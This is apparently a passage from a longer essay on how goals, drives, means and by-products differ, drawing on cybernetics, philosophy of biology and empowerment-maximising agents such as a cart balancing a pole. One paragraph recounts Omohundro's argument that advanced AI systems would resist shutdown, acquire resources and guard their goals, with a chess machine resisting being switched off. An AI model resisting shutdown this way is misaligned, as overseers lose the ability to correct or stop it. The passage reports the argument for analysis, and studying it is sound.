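A woman cycles to work every morning. When her road is closed she finds another, so getting to work is her goal. She usually arrives warm, but if a cold wind chills her she doesn't ride round the block to warm up, so the warmth is a by-product. Her neighbour cycles because he hates sitting still. When the road is closed, he rides off in whatever direction is open, so he has a drive to keep moving.

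An outcome is a *goal* of a system if the system brings it about across a stated range of starting points and disturbances, changing its actions whenever the outcome requires it. A system with a *drive* also adjusts its actions, but to secure a condition that many outcomes satisfy, and it drops one outcome for another that satisfies the condition better. A *by-product* is a result that the system's behaviour regularly produces but that the system does nothing to restore when that behaviour stops producing it.

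The woman also pumps up her tyres. Full tyres are a *means*, because she acts to keep them full but would stop if she started taking the train. They meet the definition of a goal for as long as they are useful to her. A *final aim* is something a system would pursue even if it led to nothing else. Both means and by-products can disappear when a system's final aim changes, but the system acts to restore only its means when something disrupts them.

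Experiments can separate a goal from something that normally accompanies it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Wright says that artificial lights can show that the animals respond to brightness. The habit probably evolved because of something that varies with brightness, such as the danger from predators. By the definitions above, constant brightness is the goal and each animal's safety is a by-product, even though safety explains why plankton have the habit.

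### From torpedoes to marbles

A well-known attempt to define purpose for machines grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Pickering says in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a condition, but a clock does not, although its maker had a purpose. They thought purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour so as to reduce that distance. They judged a system only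 by its inputs and outputs, so on their account it makes no difference whether a cart's program measures the tilt or counts options, as long as the pushes are the same.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost all of this. He noted that their definition of behaviour, any change of a thing relative to its surroundings, applies even to a motionless object if other things move around it. He also found it hard to identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run may end with a hit, an explosion and a sinking ship, and someone has to say which of these is the goal. Feedback gives part of the answer, since the torpedo's steering corrects for a miss but nothing in the torpedo corrects for a faulty fuse.

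In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They asked readers to imagine a car chasing a man to run him down, and to consider what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and machinery were driving instead of a person.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, looked for two signs of a goal. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system compensates for disturbances. In mammals, for example, the kidneys and muscles keep the blood at about 90 per cent water. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl shows both signs, because it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns after a push.

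To exclude such cases, Nagel required the variables that govern the behaviour to be independent, meaning that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this requirement because its angle determines how hard gravity pulls it back. For a 100-gram bob ten degrees from vertical, the force is always 0.17 newtons. A thermostat system meets the requirement because the boiler can be on or off at any temperature until the thermostat's wiring links the two. Nagel's own example was the governor of a steam engine, whose arms can spread to any width at any engine speed when the governor is disconnected from the engine.

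Bedau answers with two more pendulums, neither of which seems to have gained a goal. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. The other has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so two independent forces return it to the bottom. Nagel later said that the link between disturbance and correction must come from the system's structure, not from laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that a marble's tendency to return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on structure, because shattering the bowl removes that tendency. Turning the bowl upside down reverses the marble's response, just as swapping two wires reverses a thermostat's.

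The 1943 paper suggests another way to exclude the marble. It counts behaviour as active only if the object supplies the energy for it, whereas a marble rolls back using energy from the push that displaced it. This requirement isn't enough by itself, because a cooling cup of tea meets it and nobody thinks tea has a goal. Tea at 80 degrees in a room at 20 supplies its own heat, loses it about half as fast once it has cooled to 50, and ends up at room temperature. Its distance from that final condition controls its output.

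But nobody could rewire the tea to lose heat more slowly when it is hotter. Requiring both a source of energy and a response that somebody could rewire excludes the tea, the marble and the pendulums but keeps the thermostat with its boiler. This combined test would also exclude a bird that soars home to its nest, because Rosenblueth and colleagues classify soaring as passive, so the test is useful as a rule of thumb but not as a definition.

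| Test | Hanging pendulum | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat and boiler | Cart with a motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns to one condition after many disturbances | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| supplies the energy for the correction | no | no | yes | yes |
| somebody could rewire the response | no | only by reshaping the bowl | yes | yes |
| has a part that stands for the condition | no | no | arguably the dial | depends on the program |

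On the first three tests, the pendulum and the ball come to rest at the lowest point as a by-product of gravity and friction. A warm room is a modest goal for the thermostat, and an upright pole is a goal for any cart that returns the pole to upright after it tips.

Nagel was unsure that the boundary between goal-directed and other behaviour is objective. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) quotes his remark that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. People may reclassify a behaviour as they learn more about its mechanism.

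### Guidance from inside and outside

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that the core idea of a goal is wanting something, and that we extend the word to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. As Okasha explains, Nagel considered a tadpole's growth into a frog a clear case of a goal-directed process, and objected that nothing in the tadpole's genes usefully resembles a desire.

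Okasha thinks that behaviour alone is compatible with too many possible goals. A salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up. Feedback from the stream can't explain this, because the stream is gone, but an inner state that represents the stream could. Okasha considers such a state, which need not be conscious, the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common. If they don't have it in common, he concludes that they aren't a natural kind and that people may just be projecting goals onto nature.

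The dial of a thermostat is a crude example of such a state. If someone turns it from 20 to 18, the boiler heats the room to 18 instead. The engineer's cart may have a similar part, a reward term for the pole's angle. The empowerment cart has only scores for the states it could enter next. If these scores represent anything, they represent how many options each state would give the cart. On this account, the cart aims to have many options, and keeping the pole upright is at most a means to that.

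The biologist Daniel McShea argues that something larger surrounds a goal-directed thing and directs it, as a spreading cloud of nutrients directs a bacterium towards the cloud's source. If the bacterium strays, the cloud still surrounds and guides it. This explains persistence without assuming an inner picture of the goal, and it fits the thermostat, which responds to the air in the room. But it also seems to fit a marble in a bowl, since the bowl surrounds the marble and directs it from every side. The account fits a cart with a generic objective less well, because the landscape of scores that directs the cart towards upright exists only in the program.

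### A catch on the pole

A cart that maximises empowerment, roughly the range of options open to it, can't have an upright pole as its final aim, even if it rights the pole after every nudge. Suppose an engineer adds a catch that locks the pole permanently once it comes within a degree of vertical. A cart whose final aim is an upright pole should let the catch close, because the pole can then never fall. The empowerment cart should avoid the catch, because its pushes can't change the angle of a locked pole.

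The engineer could instead place the catch at 30 degrees, just inside the 36-degree limit at which the simulated carts stop. A cart that aims to keep the pole upright should then avoid the catch, while one that only has to stay within that limit has no reason to avoid it. The occupancy cart with β = 0, which is rewarded only for varying its pushes, would benefit from using either catch, because it could then push at random without tipping the pole too far.

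| What the cart maximises | Catch at vertical | Catch at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| time with the pole upright | lets it close | avoids it |
| time alive | no reason to avoid it | no reason to avoid it |
| action entropy (occupancy, β = 0) | lets it close | lets it close |
| empowerment | avoids it | avoids it |

These are predictions from the objectives, and they assume that each cart recomputes its policy with the catch in place. If they are right, an upright pole is a means to an end for the empowerment cart, but only a by-product for the occupancy cart on the ordinary track, whose pole passes through the vertical as the cart swings it from side to side. The occupancy cart acts to keep the pole's angle below 36 degrees as a means of keeping all five of its actions.

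### Drives that serve a goal

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, used the word "drive" for a tendency that is usually a means to some other goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their goals, would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers prevented it. For example, a machine built only to win at chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win while it is off.

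Like the drives defined above, these tendencies aren't directed at a particular outcome. But for the chess machine, staying on is only a means to winning. If it could win only by sacrificing itself, doing so would serve its goal. With a generic objective, by contrast, having options is the final aim, and particular outcomes matter only if they help provide them.

Suppose a customer can afford only one of the ten things a shop sells. If she wants a coat, her money is a means of getting it, so she spends it. An agent with the same money that only maximises the number of purchases still open to it has ten options before it buys anything and none afterwards, so it keeps the money. Both would try to stop a thief, and an observer who saw only that might think they had the same drive. To tell them apart, the observer has to see whether they spend the money when a coat is for sale.

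Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explicitly accept this reversal. On their view, food and other rewards are a means of occupying future paths, and survival matters only because a living agent can keep taking new actions and reaching new states. Their agents will puzzle anyone who thinks every drive must serve a further goal, because these agents have no further goal.

### Food, a cat and a noisy room

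In the simplest experiment, an agent lives in four connected rooms, each with a food source in one corner. It has nine possible moves, including staying still. Every step uses one unit of energy, and in the main run a visit to food restores ten, up to a maximum of 100. The occupancy agent stored energy and made long trips through all four rooms. A second agent, which maximised food and acted at random just often enough to survive as long as the first, spent most of its time near one source. A third, which always moved at random, starved before exploring much of the arena.

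When the occupancy agent had five units of energy left and was close to food, its policy put almost all the probability on a single move. The formula for the best policy shows how one objective can produce both the wandering and this direct approach. Suppose eight of the nine moves lead to starvation, and the ninth leads to a life with nine equally good moves at every step. At a discount of 0.9, that life has a value of ln 9 / (1 − 0.9), or about 22, while death has a value of zero. The policy then makes the ninth move nearly 400 million times as likely as any other move. If the agent has plenty of energy and all nine moves are equally safe, it picks each one a ninth of the time.

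Food meets the definition of a goal while the agent is hungry, because the agent reaches it from different places using the moves each place requires. The agent wanders off when it is full, so food is a means rather than a final aim.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha discusses, used a similar change to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in rats. If a rat keeps pressing a lever after the experimenter has made the food unattractive, the pressing is a habit. The occupancy agent passes this test when the food loses its value because the agent is full, since its policy depends on its energy. If the food stopped supplying energy, an agent with a fixed policy would keep returning to it and fail the test.

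In another experiment, the agent is a mouse in an arena with a cat, one source of food, and a home that the cat can't enter. The cat tends to move towards the mouse. The mouse often lured the cat away and then ran round an obstacle to reach the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. It fled from the cat when its energy was high, but risked being caught when it was close to starving.

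This behaviour meets Nagel's test of plasticity, because the mouse reached the food by different routes. However, its equal use of both routes is better evidence of a drive for variety than of a goal. A mouse that got one point per step alive also reached the food, but went clockwise in about 90 per cent of its rotations. It may still be plastic, because plasticity only requires the ability to use another route when necessary. To test this, an experimenter would have to block its usual route and let it work out a new policy.

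The drive is clearer in the noisy room. The researchers made every move in one of the four rooms take the agent to a random neighbouring square. If the agent can land on any of eight squares, the entropy of its next state is ln 8, so at β = 0.3 the room adds about 0.62 points per step, compared with 2.20 for a free choice among nine moves.

Agents spent more time in the noisy room as β increased. They spent less time there as they gave more weight to the future, because they couldn't reliably get food inside. The agent is drawn to uncertainty of any kind, and it gives up some of it now if staying alive will let it have more later. Its attraction to uncertainty therefore meets the definition of a drive, and being in the room is not a final aim.

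The fourth experiment gave the simulated quadruped an energy reserve and a source of food. When the quadruped started far from the food, it walked straight there and afterwards made random trips away. In another version, half of the arena disturbed its movements. The quadruped preferred that half more strongly as β increased, but avoided it when the disturbances were strong enough to cause a fall.

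The quadruped's approach to food seems to meet the definition of a goal, in a body far more complicated than a point on a grid. But the comparison of its speeds before and after the first meal includes only runs in which it found the food. The main text doesn't give the share of runs that succeeded, so it's hard to judge how persistent the behaviour is. Moving the food while the quadruped is on its way would be a stricter test, if its policy uses the food's position.

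### Where the calculation happens

In all four experiments, the researchers' program did most of the computation before the test. For the grid worlds, it calculated the value of every state exactly, so the agent only had to compare the stored values of the states it could reach next. For the quadruped, a neural network learned to approximate the values. The empowerment cart, by contrast, estimates the empowerment of possible next states while it acts.

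Wissner-Gross and Freer describe two further possibilities. In one, the causal entropic force is a real microscopic force that acts directly on an object, so nothing needs to calculate the disc's possible futures, just as a thrown ball doesn't compare paths to minimise its action. In the other, an agent estimates the force by sampling imagined futures from its learned model of the world.

The two discs could move in the same way. But if the force is a law of nature, it fixes the push for every state, so the disc fails Nagel's test, much as a marble does. If an agent calculates the push, somebody could rewire the agent to do the opposite, so the disc passes. In the simulation, the disc is a few numbers in a program that calculates both collisions and entropic pushes. We can choose whether to call the entropic push part of the physics or part of a controller, so Nagel's test gives no definite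 result.

The same problem arises with a look-up table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and finds each reply by searching the list. It would talk as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own and would only show the intelligence of its programmers.

Someone could build a cart in the same way, with a table that lists a push for every state. If each of the four numbers that describe the cart and pole can take 100 values, the table has 100 million entries. A program that samples futures could fill in the table, which could then control the cart without further sampling. Someone could also train a network to produce the same pushes. Apart from small rounding errors, the carts controlled by the program, the table and the network would behave identically.

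Behaviour alone can't distinguish the planner from the table if the table covers every situation that anyone tests. When the pole's length changes, a planner with a correct model can recalculate, while the other two can't. But the table could include the length as a fifth number. With ten possible lengths, it would have a billion entries and match the planner for all of them.

All three carts again have the same goal by Dennett's test. On an inner-state account, the planner has the best claim to having that goal, because it represents possible futures and compares them. The table has no such states, so the goal belongs to whatever filled it in. The network is harder to classify, because it might represent the number of options or it might have learned a set of shortcuts. Okasha gives the real example of *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey and seem to plan them in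 advance, although experiments suggest that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

Biehl and Virgo's test requires a machine's internal states to work as consistent beliefs and its outputs to be optimal, but it doesn't require the machine to arrive at those outputs by planning. For a cart that senses its complete state, the belief can simply be the latest reading. The rule that turns this belief into a push could be a table, which would pass if it gave the best pushes.

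The table below shows where each account would place the goal or drive of the large disc in the 2013 tool puzzle.

| Account | The force is a law of nature | A planner samples futures | A look-up table gives the same pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a pattern that helps prediction | the disc | the disc with its planner | the disc with its table |
| Nagel's independent variables | nowhere | the disc with its planner | the disc with its table |
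| an inner state like wanting | nowhere | the planner | whatever filled the table, if anything |
| machines only borrow goals from people | nowhere | the designer | the designer |

The last account has trouble with the cart that balances a pole upright, because no designer asked it to. The only aim it could have borrowed from a designer is to have options.

### Two arguments about the upright pole

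The best argument that an upright pole is a goal starts from the cart's pushes, which change between swinging the pole up and balancing it, as an upright pole requires. If a controller supplies those pushes, then unlike a pendulum's motion, they don't follow from physical law alone. The pole may be upright only because that keeps options open, but a cyclist who keeps the tyres full for a similar reason still has the goal of full tyres. So the cart has the goal of an upright pole, at least as a means.

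The weakest premise in this argument is the comparison with the cyclist. She can think about her tyres separately from her journey and decide to pump them up first, but a program that compares the scores of the next few states never picks out "upright" as something to secure, even though the upright states happen to score highest. Someone who accepts behaviour as sufficient won't think this difference matters. Anyone who requires an inner state will say that staying upright is not a means for the cart, which has only a final aim and the movements that further it.

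The best argument that the cart has only a drive starts from the prediction that it would give up the upright pole if another position offered more options. On this argument, a system with a goal keeps pursuing it even when it no longer serves anything else. The cart would not keep the pole upright in that case, so an upright pole is not its goal. Only the push towards options would stay constant, and that push is not directed at any particular outcome.

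The prediction for the 2013 cart is uncertain because Kappen's objection leaves open which quantity the program increased. But the weakest premise is that only final aims are goals. By that standard, a man who runs for a train only to get to work doesn't have the goal of catching it. The premise may also undermine the distinction it is meant to support. If final aims are goals, and the cart pursues options for their own sake, then having many options is its goal, and the drive differs from other goals only in how many outcomes would satisfy it.
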